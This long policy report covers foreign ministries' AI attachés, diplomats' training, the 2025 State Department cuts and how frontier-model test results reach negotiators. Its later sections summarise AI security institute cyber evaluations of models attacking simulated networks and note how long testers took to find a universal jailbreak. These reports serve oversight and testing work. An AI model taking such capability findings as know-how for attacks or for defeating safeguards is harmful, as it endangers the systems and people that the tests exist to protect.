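Ittelson and Rauchbauer wrote after a bad year for technology shares. They thought the region was at a turning point and expected online meetings to make a local presence less important. The rise of the AI companies has since confirmed the region's importance, at least for now. Online meetings make it easier to reach a company's policy staff from a distant capital, but a researcher is more likely to mention a worrying result over coffee than on a scheduled video call with a foreign government.

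### San Francisco, Washington or Beijing

An attaché in San Francisco can get to know the people who build and test models. One in Washington is close to Congress and the federal departments, which decide on export controls and what the US government shares with its allies. AI companies also have policy staff there.

Most countries already have political and economic officers in Washington who can follow legislation. These countries should put their first additional post in San Francisco, with a travel budget for regular visits to Washington. A country with only a small embassy in the United States may do better to put its specialist in Washington, where one person can follow both the government and the companies' lobbyists.

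A government can test open-weight Chinese models at home, but it needs an attaché in Beijing to understand what Chinese officials worry about, who advises them, and how Chinese developers test models before release. A negotiator who has only American sources on these points is likely to misjudge the Chinese side.

Where in China a ministry should post an attaché depends on which companies it wants to follow. Ittelson and Rauchbauer place Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei in Beijing's Zhongguancun district, but Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou and the other two in Shenzhen. Moonshot and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, are in Beijing. DeepSeek is in Hangzhou, about an hour by train from Shanghai, so a ministry with a consulate in Shanghai could cover part of the industry from there.

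The Houston case shows the risk of relying on a single post. When the consulate closed, China's public reporting on American technology nearly stopped. A foreign government's reporting on Chinese AI could suffer the same way if its only AI specialist in China works from a consulate that Beijing shuts. At least one colleague elsewhere should know who the attaché's contacts are and have met some of them.

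### Which ministry should be the employer

An attaché from a science or digital ministry knows whom to ask about a strange result. But the negotiators work in the foreign ministry, and an attaché employed by that ministry is more likely to write reports with them in mind.

The Dutch government's *Attachénotitie 2025* (2025) describes a system in which ministries other than the foreign ministry send specialist attachés to embassies and continue to direct their work. The attachés' tasks should fit the government-wide goals for the host country, and the attaché or the sending ministry has to discuss the attaché's individual plan with the head of the embassy before writing it. The attaché and the sending ministry then decide what the attaché contributes to the embassy's annual plan.

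Creating a post takes time under these rules. The sending ministry, the embassy and the responsible department of the foreign ministry must first agree on the post's purpose and practical matters. The attaché can't start until the embassy has a suitable, secure workplace, and the foreign ministry passes on building costs above €15,000. These precautions are sensible for someone who handles confidential test results, but a ministry that wants an attaché in place for a particular round of talks has to start early.

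The planning calendar suits frontier AI less well. The foreign ministry sends instructions for the annual plans in early September, ministries comment in November, and approval follows in January. If a model shows a new capability in February, the approved plan will not cover it. An AI attaché's plan should leave some time unassigned and let the AI unit change priorities during the year.

The Dutch rules also don't guarantee that safety negotiators will see an attaché's reports. An attaché from the economic ministry could follow the rules and still send every report on frontier models only to colleagues who work on investment. The rules call for active exchange of information, but that may not be enough when two ministries disagree about regulating a company. It would be better for the technical ministry to employ the attaché and for the foreign ministry to have the right to set questions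 and receive the answers at the same time as the technical ministry. The negotiators would then still be entitled to the reports if the employing ministry disappeared in a reorganisation, as Britain's did.

### How a trade target crowds out safety

An attaché's employer matters less than what the attaché has to deliver. In a month with 20 working days, an attaché with a target for attracting investment might spend six days on a visiting trade delegation, five on two events, four on introductions for companies, and two on travel and administration. That would leave three days for reporting, which a second delegation would use up. If the attaché split those three days equally between AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, semiconductors and telecoms, AI would get just over half a day, to cover safety as well as news about start-ups and research grants.

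The trade work takes priority even when the attaché cares about safety, because it has fixed dates and somebody is waiting for it. It is also easier to count. Swissnex can report that it supported 151 start-ups in 2025, but an attaché who warned that a test was out of date has no comparable figure. Funding adds to the pressure, since Swissnex says that partners from business, universities and government pay at least two-thirds of the cost of its activities. A university will help pay for a symposium that brings it new contacts, but it has little reason to fund a confidential memo on a model's ability to deceive its testers.

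Combining trade promotion with safety work also creates a conflict of interest. An attaché who hopes that a frontier developer will open an office at home may avoid asking it about a failed safety test. The developer also has reason to be cautious, because it can't be sure that what it tells a trade promoter won't reach competitors in the attaché's home country. Fedasiuk and colleagues' study gives companies good reason to worry about this with China, and other governments' attachés may face the same suspicion if they also scout for technology.

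Security officials may place further, conflicting demands on the attaché. RUSI's *From SINners to SaiNTs*, a 2025 commentary on the British network, predicts that the network's staff will be caught between ministers who want new technology partnerships and export controls that forbid them. An attaché needs to know in advance which of these aims comes first.

Ministries do have a respectable reason for combining trade and science. Trade results help to justify the cost of an expensive post, and companies may be more willing to see someone who can offer them something. In a small consulate this may be the only way to get a specialist at all. But where a ministry is paying for a post to support safety negotiations, the job description should protect that work:

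- **Time:** The attaché spends at least three days a week on frontier AI safety, and the head of the post needs the AI unit's consent to reassign them.
- **Targets:** The attaché has no targets for investment, exports or start-ups. A colleague handles those and deals with the developers on commercial matters.
- **Questions:** Every three months the negotiators and the government's testers send a short list of things they need to know, with room for surprises.
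- **Reports:** Urgent findings go to the AI unit and the testers within two working days. Each report gives the model's version, the test conditions and the source, and makes clear whether the attaché saw the result or only heard about it.
- **Appraisal:** The AI unit judges the attaché by whether the reports answered its questions or corrected a mistake in a brief. The number of reports does not count, since that would reward padding.

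The attaché's protected time is the hardest part to enforce. When a minister arrives with thirty business leaders, everyone at a small consulate has to help, probably including the attaché. The ministry can allow for a few such weeks a year, but it should record them so that it can tell if delegations are taking up half the year and the attaché has in effect become another trade officer.

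## Recruiting, training and keeping diplomats who understand AI

Protecting an attaché's time helps only if the ministry has found a good attaché and can keep that person for several years. The AI unit that reads the attaché's reports also needs to recruit and keep good people. The best-documented attempt to do this was at the US State Department's cyber bureau. Congress's auditors examined the bureau from the planning stage onwards, and reporters then covered the cuts that undid much of that effort.

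### Finding the people

Most diplomats who work on AI don't need a scientific degree. Blomquist argues in *Expert Insight* that they need technical fluency instead, which means knowing enough about training data, model design and benchmarks to question an engineer and notice when a technical claim matters for policy. She writes for the Oxford China Policy Lab, which runs a fellowship for such people and so benefits from demand for them. But her standard is close to what a negotiator on AI safety has to understand personally, and a ministry can teach that to its existing staff.

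The few specialists who can tell a negotiator how far to trust a test result are harder to find. A ministry can hire them from outside, borrow them from its government's AI security institute, or take them on as fellows.

Lateral hiring brings in people in mid-career from companies or universities. They can stay for years, which makes it worthwhile to teach them diplomacy. Some people doubt that they fit in. *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Damon Small, a board member of the firm Xcape, joked that bringing a fleet of cybersecurity experts into the State Department was like asking a career diplomat to debug a crashed operating system. The comparison would be fair if the recruits were there to repair computers, but in a foreign ministry they would read test reports, question developers and correct draft clauses. Their independence is a more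 serious difficulty, because a recruit from a frontier developer may still own shares in it. The ministry should insist that the recruit sell those shares before seeing another company's results.

A secondment from an AI security institute avoids this conflict. The institute keeps paying one of its testers, who works in the foreign ministry for a year or so and then goes back. Someone who has run capability evaluations can judge other people's results, probably holds a security clearance already, and can call colleagues when a new model comes out. However, the institute has to do without an experienced tester during the secondment. Because the institute has made promises to companies, it and the ministry should agree in writing beforehand on what the tester may tell the negotiators.

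Diplomats can also spend time in organisations that work on AI. In *Beyond Borders*, Blaser, a retired American diplomat, proposes a six-month fellowship that would place American diplomats in foreign ministries and international bodies with advanced AI projects. He is mainly interested in tools for consular work, visas and crisis response. But six months would also suit a placement at an AI security institute, where a diplomat could watch testers build a simulated network from start to finish and learn where they have to use their judgement.

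The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs one of two well-known programs that have brought American scientists into the State Department temporarily. It places scientists and engineers in federal agencies, normally for a year with the option of a second. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* still lists the State Department for 2026–27 but does not give the number of fellows, so the intake could be very small.

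The Jefferson fellowships brought in tenured professors to spend a year as advisers at the State Department or the foreign aid agency USAID, whose functions the State Department has since taken over. The programme is closed to applications, according to the National Academies' *Jefferson Science Fellowships*. Few fellows were likely to stay, because they had secure jobs to go back to, but under the terms in the 2020 *Jefferson Science Fellowship Program* they remained available to the department afterwards. A ministry that copied this would gradually build up a group of professors who know how the ministry works and can answer questions at short notice.

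| Route | Who comes | Length of stay | Afterwards | Position in the United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral hiring | Specialists from companies and universities | Several years or permanent | Can stay | The department has asked for 32 new civil service posts, some of them in technology |
| Secondment from an AI security institute | Testers | A year or so, by agreement | Return to the institute | Unclear |
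| AAAS fellowship | Scientists and engineers | One year, often two | Can apply for a government job | Open, numbers unclear |
| Jefferson fellowship | Tenured professors | One year | Return to university but stay available | Closed to applications |

Any ministry that starts one of these schemes should record where its fellows go, because the share who stay in diplomacy would show how much the scheme is worth. Until such figures exist, secondment looks like the best first step for a government that has an AI security institute. A government without one should hire someone on a four- or five-year contract. One-year fellows are good at teaching colleagues, but they may leave before the talks they prepared for begin.

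A ministry also needs a steady supply of junior diplomats to train. In August 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded to know why the State Department had taken no new fellows from three programmes. The Pickering and Rangel fellowships lead students into the diplomatic service, and the third prepares information technology specialists for it. The department took none despite legal requirements, according to his office's *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Demands Answers from Rubio* (2026). None of the programmes produces AI experts, but if the department takes in fewer technically minded juniors now, it will have fewer to promote in ten years.

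### What the courses teach

The Foreign Service Institute, the State Department's training college, has a course for cyber and digital policy officers. The department wanted a trained officer at every embassy by the end of 2024. By March 2025, it had trained more than 250 people in about two years, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025). This was testimony to a House subcommittee by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

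That looks like enough to cover all 254 of the State Department's diplomatic posts, a figure from its *FY2027 Department of State Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), but training has to continue because diplomats change jobs. If a posting lasts three years, keeping one trained officer at each post takes about 85 new graduates a year, unless earlier graduates go on to similar jobs. The institute was training more than that, so the target was realistic as long as the course continued.

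The number of graduates doesn't measure what they learned, and Love-Grayer gives neither the length of the course nor any test results. The officers also cover a wide field, from cybercrime and telecommunications to internet freedom, so frontier AI was probably a small part of the course.

The institute had its own line of $89.3 million in the department's main operating budget in 2025, but has none for 2026 or 2027. The money probably moved to the human resources bureau, which is now responsible for training as well as recruitment and whose budget rose by $68 million in 2026. Training continues but may have shrunk, because if the money did move, the combined total fell from about $223 million in 2025 to $202 million in 2026. The department has asked for $191 million for 2027.

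Diplomats who can't attend a course in the capital can study AI governance online with DiploFoundation or read *AI for Diplomats*, an introduction from Harvard's Belfer Center that takes about twenty minutes. The introduction explains the difference between systems that follow written rules and those that learn from data, the stages of training a language model, and some uses of AI in the US government.

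In a passage especially useful to negotiators, the primer explains that a user's message is only part of what a chatbot's model receives. The system also adds instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and descriptions of tools, so two teams can get different results from the same model. The primer also recommends asking under what conditions a system fails, how often, and whether an adversary can manipulate it. These are good questions to ask about a capability evaluation too.

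But the primer is mostly about using AI in a ministry, and it doesn't cover dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds or incident reporting. Its account of language models centres on chatbots, although frontier models now carry out long tasks as agents. A diplomat who read only the primer would not learn that a model can break into a company network without help.

Measuring what diplomats learn would cost very little. A course could begin by asking them to review a draft clause with a known flaw, such as a compute threshold that nobody can revise, and then test them on a similar clause six months after the last lesson. If most of them miss the flaw both times, the teachers need to change the course.

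The Dutch government calls investment in diplomats' knowledge and skills essential. Its strategy promises embassies more knowledge so that they can present Dutch positions with authority and spot opportunities, and the government plans to work with an AI competence centre that is still being developed. The strategy gives no budget, headcount or deadline for this. Part of the passage is about diplomats using AI in their own work, so the ministry could claim to have kept its promise even if it only taught staff to write better prompts.

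The American target of one trained officer per embassy was crude, but Congress could check it. The Dutch ministry could set a similar target before its first progress report to parliament, due in 2028. For example, it might promise that every embassy in a country with a frontier developer will have someone who has passed a test on capability evaluations.

### How the State Department built its bureau

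The State Department had a coordinator for cyber issues from 2011. In 2019 it sent Congress its first plan for a full bureau, with 80 staff and a budget of $20.8 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Dept of State Eyes Cybersecurity Diplomacy Bureau*. GAO objected that the department had not involved other agencies, and later that it had not used data to justify the proposal. The department then consulted the agencies and reviewed its gaps in staff and skills.

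The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened in April 2022, with a broader remit than in the 2019 plan. Its head was an ambassador-at-large subject to Senate confirmation, and Nate Fick was the first to hold the post. CyberScoop reports that Congress also established the bureau in law that year. According to Love-Grayer, the department allocated the bureau about $24 million and 108 positions in both 2023 and 2024.

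In January 2023 the department added a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, whose office led its strategy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The envoy reported to the secretary of state and the bureau to the deputy secretary. These short reporting lines were an advantage because both could get quick decisions from the department's leaders. Officials told GAO that becoming a bureau had helped them cut through bureaucracy and had raised technical literacy in the department, though they were judging their own work.

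In a January 2024 review, GAO found that the bureau was operating but still needed to hire and train people. Fick told the auditors that it would be hard to compete with private employers for people with the right skills. The bureau had started a programme for staff to share their knowledge, was looking for new ways to hire, and was building links with universities and companies. The department was also working on a way to identify employees with cyber skills across its offices.

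The most promising measure was to make fluency in cyber topics one of the criteria for choosing ambassadors. This costs the ministry nothing, and ambitious diplomats study what gets them promoted. A ministry could do the same for AI, but it would have to test what candidates know, or everyone would soon claim AI fluency on their CV whether or not they had it.

Bureau officials also told GAO that their work overlapped with the envoy's in some areas, including where AI policy met internet governance, and this weakness mattered later.

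### The cuts of 2025

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation of the State Department on 22 April 2025. He promised to remove redundant offices and end programmes that were neither required by law nor in line with America's core national interests, NAFSA reports. The cyber bureau moved from the deputy secretary to the department's economic growth office, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025). A week later, GAO noted that the bureau could lose its direct line to the leadership, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Watchdog cites potential improvements for State’s cyber diplomacy office amid agency reorg* (2025).

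The layoffs followed in July, after the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's block. About 1,350 people across the department lost their jobs. The cyber bureau lost about half of the team that dealt with individual countries and regions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025). The article relies on anonymous current and former officials and an unofficial tally, so the bureau figure is approximate.

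The cuts to two other offices did more damage to the department's knowledge of AI. The bureau had expected to take in staff from the technology envoy's office and the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, including AI specialists and quantum computing scientists with doctorates. A former official told Nextgov/FCW that the department had largely eliminated both offices instead. It is unclear how firm the plan to move staff was. Two months earlier, *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office* (McKenzie, 2025) had found no apparent plan to merge the cooperation office into another unit.

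| Unit | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy | 108 funded positions | Fewer, but the total is unclear |
| Its office for countries and regions | About 10 people | About 5 |
| Office of Science and Technology Cooperation | About 20 people | Largely eliminated |
| Technology envoy's office | Unclear | Largely eliminated |
| Whole department | Unclear | About 3,000 fewer people, half of whom left voluntarily; 17,236 projected for 2027 |

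The department's spokespeople said the cuts would streamline its work, remove redundancies and match the workforce to new priorities. Fox News reported an overall reduction of about 3,000 staff and quoted an official who complained that previously "they couldn't tell you how many people worked here". The American Foreign Service Association, which represents diplomats, called the loss of expertise a "catastrophic blow", according to 1A's *If You Can Keep It* (2026).

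The department's complaint about redundancy had some basis, since the bureau's own officials had told GAO about the overlap with the envoy. Merging the envoy's staff into the bureau would have removed that overlap and kept their knowledge. But the department dismissed many of the specialists before they could move, so it also lost much of what they knew.

McKenzie's account of the cooperation office shows that staff who are not diplomats are the most exposed when a ministry makes cuts. The office employed diplomats, civil servants, contractors and fellows. The department could reassign the diplomats, but the others were set to lose their jobs. Contracts and fellowships are among the quickest ways to bring in specialists, but they also make those specialists easy to let go. Reassigning a diplomat who has learned about AI also wastes that knowledge if the new job is issuing visas.

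### The position in late 2026

The cyber bureau survived, perhaps because Congress had written it into law, but the law did not protect its staff or its place near the top of the department. The reorganisation divided it into three entities, according to *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* (Matishak, 2026). The ambassador's post stayed empty for about a year and a half after Fick left in January 2025.

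Adam Cassady, who was confirmed on 7 August 2026, came from the government's telecommunications agency. At his hearing in April, he said he had no strong view yet on whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China, but would "very, very quickly" develop one. An ambassador who is still forming a view on such a question needs well-informed staff. Matishak thinks it is unclear how much influence Cassady will have.

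One of the three entities is the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the department formally launched in March 2026. It has five offices and reports to the under secretary for arms control and international security, according to Computer Weekly. Its head, Anny Vu, previously ran the American embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires. JNS's *State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* reports that two of the bureau's other leaders came from public diplomacy in the Americas and from work on Afghanistan and Pakistan.

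Vu's knowledge of China would be valuable in talks on frontier AI, and the bureau's place in the arms control branch puts it close to people who know how to verify an agreement. However, none of Vu's three previous posts was technical, and at the launch the department had not disclosed how many people Vu would lead. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* describes the bureau's main task as countering the use of advanced technology by adversaries such as Iran, China and Russia, whereas an agreement on frontier AI safety would have to cover American developers as well.

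Judging by its budget, the department has cut technology diplomacy less than the layoffs suggest. The cyber bureau's operating budget, which excludes salaries, fell from $6.8 million in 2025 to $5.4 million in 2026. But Emerging Threats received another $4.3 million, so together the two had more than the cyber bureau had in 2025, although Emerging Threats also covers outer space and critical infrastructure. The department has requested $9.2 million for 32 new civil service posts, or nearly $290,000 each, including some in Emerging Threats. If any of these posts go to AI specialists, the department will be paying to replace people it laid off in 2025.

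It is hard to tell from the outside who at the State Department would negotiate an AI safety agreement. The envoy whose job description included AI has gone, the cyber ambassador works for the economic branch, and Emerging Threats concentrates on hostile states. It was the Treasury secretary who explained the new incident channel with China in September.

### Rotation

Even without cuts, most foreign ministries lose knowledge because they rotate diplomats every few years. Rotation is meant to keep diplomats from growing too close to the host country and to share out the difficult posts. These are good reasons to move a political officer, but they apply much less to someone at headquarters who follows capability evaluations.

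If a newcomer needs six months to become fully useful and spends the last two months winding down and moving, a one-year fellow has four fully useful months, a third of the stay. A two-year posting gives 16 out of 24, and a four-year posting 40 out of 48. If a month's overlap with the previous holder cut the learning period from six months to three, the fellow would have seven fully useful months. The ministry would gain three months of good work for one month's extra salary. These figures are assumptions, but as long as learning takes months, overlap makes the biggest proportional difference in the shortest jobs.

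A technical career track would solve more of the problem. It lets specialists rise in pay and rank within their field, without having to run a visa section or a political department first. The American civil service already offers something like this, because its members can stay in one office while diplomats rotate between posts. This arrangement kept specialists until the department chose to cut them. Some people in the cooperation office had more than ten years' experience, and Liesyl Franz, the cyber bureau's senior official for international security, had worked on cyber policy for over 20 years when the cuts reached her.

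Such a track therefore needs some protection. If the ministry closes an office, its specialists should have the right to apply for other technical jobs before the ministry dismisses them, much as diplomats can move to another posting. No one will stay long in a track with only two jobs, so it should also have enough posts to make a career, perhaps at headquarters, in San Francisco and Beijing, and on loan to an AI security institute.

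### Pay

A foreign ministry can't match what a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher. A former official told Nextgov/FCW that the technology specialists who left the State Department could earn significantly more in the private sector. People who stay accept lower pay because they value the work, so a ministry should keep the work worthwhile. A specialist who spends most of the week arranging visits, or whose corrections never reach the negotiators, has little reason to turn down a better offer.

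Higher pay for a few posts would still help, especially if the ministry aims to compete with universities, think tanks and AI security institutes rather than frontier developers. It can also hire people to whom money now matters less, such as researchers who have already done well in industry. It should also plan for some of its hires to leave, as both of Denmark's former tech ambassadors went on to work for technology companies. A ministry will lose less when this happens if it has a deputy ready.

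### Security clearance

Security clearance can keep specialists out. Investigators check a candidate's finances, travel and foreign contacts, which can take many months, and a good candidate may accept another job in the meantime. The checks are particularly awkward for AI researchers, many of whom have studied or worked in several countries. Some of those who know Chinese developers best will have the most foreign contacts to explain.

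The ministry can reduce the delay caused by security clearance by letting new recruits start on public material. Most of what a negotiator has to learn about frontier AI is in published test reports and developers' documents, so an uncleared specialist can do useful work from the first day. Secondees from other parts of government may already have clearance. The ministry could also keep former specialists' clearances active where the rules allow, so they can return for a round of talks.

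Cleared staff also need secure rooms to work in. The State Department has requested $7.8 million for 2027 to add secure rooms for the arms control branch, which now includes Emerging Threats. Staff generally have to leave their phones outside such rooms and can't use ordinary internet services inside, which makes it harder to follow a field that changes every week. An AI specialist should also have a normal desk and use the secure room only for secret material.

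### Written handovers

Diplomats cannot always overlap with their successors, because people fall ill, resign or lose their jobs at short notice. A written handover note is the easiest safeguard. Many of these notes list meetings and telephone numbers, which a successor could find elsewhere, but the reasons for past decisions are much harder to recover. If a delegation rejected a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents because its own testers could not meet it, the next negotiator needs to know that before the other side proposes it again.

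The note should also record what each source was willing to discuss, which tests the specialist had stopped trusting, and which questions were still open. The specialist should update it every three months instead of writing it in the last week. Staff at the State Department's cooperation office heard in late April 2025 that their jobs would probably end, and the layoffs came in July. Two and a half months is enough time to write a good handover note, but the note is useful only if someone remains to receive it.

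## Tracking frontier capabilities from the first test to the minister's brief

A handover note records what a specialist knew on their last day in the job. Anything testers discover after that has to reach the ministry through a chain of people, most of whom work for other organisations and have little reason to think about diplomats.

### How a result travels

A developer's own staff are nearly always the first to test a model, and they often test early versions that nobody else sees. Some developers then give an AI security institute or an independent evaluator access to the model. Outsiders rarely learn when the first test took place, so a ministry can measure only the part of its tracking lag that comes after somebody announces a result.

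The testers then publish what they found or share it in confidence. A developer usually releases a model together with a system card, its own report on the model's abilities and safeguards. Institutes take longer to publish. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026 and published the result 18 days later. Officials elsewhere in government may hear sooner, if the institute's promises to the company allow it.

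After that, someone has to judge what the result means for policy. Britain regularly does this for businesses. AISI tracks progress and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which publish advice. A negotiator instead needs to know whether the result changes a clause. If nobody has the job of judging that, the brief may still describe the old model after the whole government has heard of the new one.

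Finally, an official writes the brief, senior colleagues approve it and the negotiator reads it. Approval can take longer than the test did, and those colleagues tend to cut the test conditions because busy readers want one sentence.

A one-sentence summary of the AI Security Institute's April 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would leave out important details. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the simulated company network, it got six steps further, on average, than the next best model. The testers capped each run at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that point, so a higher cap would probably have produced a better result. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for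 setting off alarms.

Mythos also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the test showed little about whether it could attack industrial systems. A hurried official might still conclude from the failure that the model couldn't attack a power station.

Press reports can also get a model's name wrong. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had access to Claude Mythos 5 in April, but it actually tested Mythos Preview that month. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, so a brief should record a model's version as well as its name.

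### Which sources to trust, and for what

System cards arrive first, but the developer chooses the tests and the wording. Independent evaluators can check a company's claims against results from other sources. Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. One of their points was that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI responded by gathering all the public evidence it could find on Mythos's hacking ability. A review like this saves a ministry weeks of reading, though it can only draw on published evidence.

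Two international sources appear more slowly. The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review of the research by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, also reports once a year. Negotiators can't rely on either for the past month's developments. The 2026 Safety Report, for example, came out in February, two months before Mythos. But other delegations find both hard to dismiss, so they are good sources for the factual paragraphs of an agreement.

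Intelligence services may have unpublished information about foreign developers, and some now take part in testing. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that an American executive order of June 2026 directs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. A negotiator with the right clearance can use such findings to decide what to accept, but usually can't show them to the other side.

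| Source | Speed | Independence | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' system cards | Day of release, though the tests are older | None | Everyone |
| AI security institutes | Sometimes before release; publication can take days or weeks more | Good, but they need the developer's cooperation | Their own government first, then the public in part |
| Independent evaluators | Days to months | Good, less so where a developer controls access or redacts the findings | Mostly everyone |
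| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yearly | Good | Everyone |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly | Good, though governments had a say in its membership | Everyone |
| Intelligence services | Unclear | Independent of developers but not of their own government | Cleared officials |

The sensible course is to brief from the system card on the day it is published, label its claims as the company's own account, and correct the brief when an institute or evaluator reports. Waiting for an independent result would leave the negotiator without a brief in the week when other delegations are most likely to ask.

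### Who tests before release

The United States has the widest access. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. In May 2026 the government announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements are voluntary, as are the British ones.

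Britain's access became less secure during 2026. A year earlier, NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, had described how the American and British institutes worked together to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without letting AISI test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had carried out a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

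Three weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic launched more models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold them from AISI until American officials had finished testing them, as Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), citing Politico. A senior American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either American testers had finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI got it, or the policy has exceptions. AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the request seems to have delayed Britain's access until after the American tests rather than prevented it.

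Even the order in which testers get access to a model has diplomatic consequences. If the United States decides when British testers see an American model, it also controls when Britain gets its evidence for any talks between the two countries.

The European Union relies on law instead. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic withheld Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the EU would secure access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Those powers let the office demand access to evaluate a model, but they don't require routine testing before release. Individual member states are in an even weaker position. According to The Decoder, Germany's cybersecurity agency was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos but gained only some insight into how the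 model works and had no chance to test it.

China also checks models before launch. Companies must register public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment. The assessment deals largely with what the chatbot may say, so foreign negotiators can't assume that it covers the dangerous capabilities AISI tests for.

### The American framework of June 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the government would see these models before any other "trusted partner", and that a classified threshold would determine which models the framework covers. Ten days after the signing, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave companies a reason to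 take the voluntary framework seriously.

Officials went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August. People who had heard the briefing described it to reporters, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly.
- It leaves out open models.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
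- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- The government encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the ones they would release.

The last point is good practice, because an early version can behave quite differently from the final one. Because no single office is responsible, allies won't know whom to ask about a result.

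Foreign ministries can't look up the details of the White House's AI framework. The White House decided to share them only with participating companies, and nobody outside the process knows whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment on this and Britain did not reply.

The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, then sued to enforce its request, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In September it narrowed the request to four categories, among them the text of the framework and the documents naming the trusted partners. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including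 a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

The government cited three exemptions for the framework, covering classified material, information that other laws protect, and privileged communications within government. Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to pass it and attackers would learn what worries American defenders. That is a reason to hide the test questions, but it doesn't explain why an ally can't know whether it is eligible to see a model, how long it would have to wait or what it would have to promise.

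Allies may also have lost a public source of information on models. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. A foreign ministry that used to read those reports now depends more on AISI and the companies.

### What a state without an institute can still learn

Much of the evidence is free to read. AISI's report on Mythos gave the budget, the number of attempts and the limits of the test, which is most of what a negotiator needs. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report covers safeguards and biology as well as hacking. Digital Watch highlights a finding that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A negotiator could use this to argue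 that a duty to maintain safeguards is realistic.

A state can also run its own tests on open-weight models, which show roughly what the leading closed models could do six months earlier. That is too late for a warning, but officials learn from the tests how to read other people's results critically.

Without an institute, a state can't easily check a closed model before release or find out what a developer left out of its system card. It also has no testers of its own to consult when published results disagree.

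### What the international network shares

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it took its present name, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

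The members mainly share methods. They met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first joint guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators and covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, get a model's best performance, and record the results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three further papers by members:

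- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.
- Canada's argued for as much openness as possible about methods, while withholding details that could help someone misuse a model or could leak into training data.
- France's advised evaluators with few resources to decide first what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

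The French advice is especially useful to a foreign ministry because it starts with the negotiator's question and then turns to the test. The joint guide could also save time in talks, since two governments that want shared tests could cite it in an annex instead of arguing over every setting. However, the members still have to agree on how to test agents, including in the attacks on simulated networks that worry governments most.

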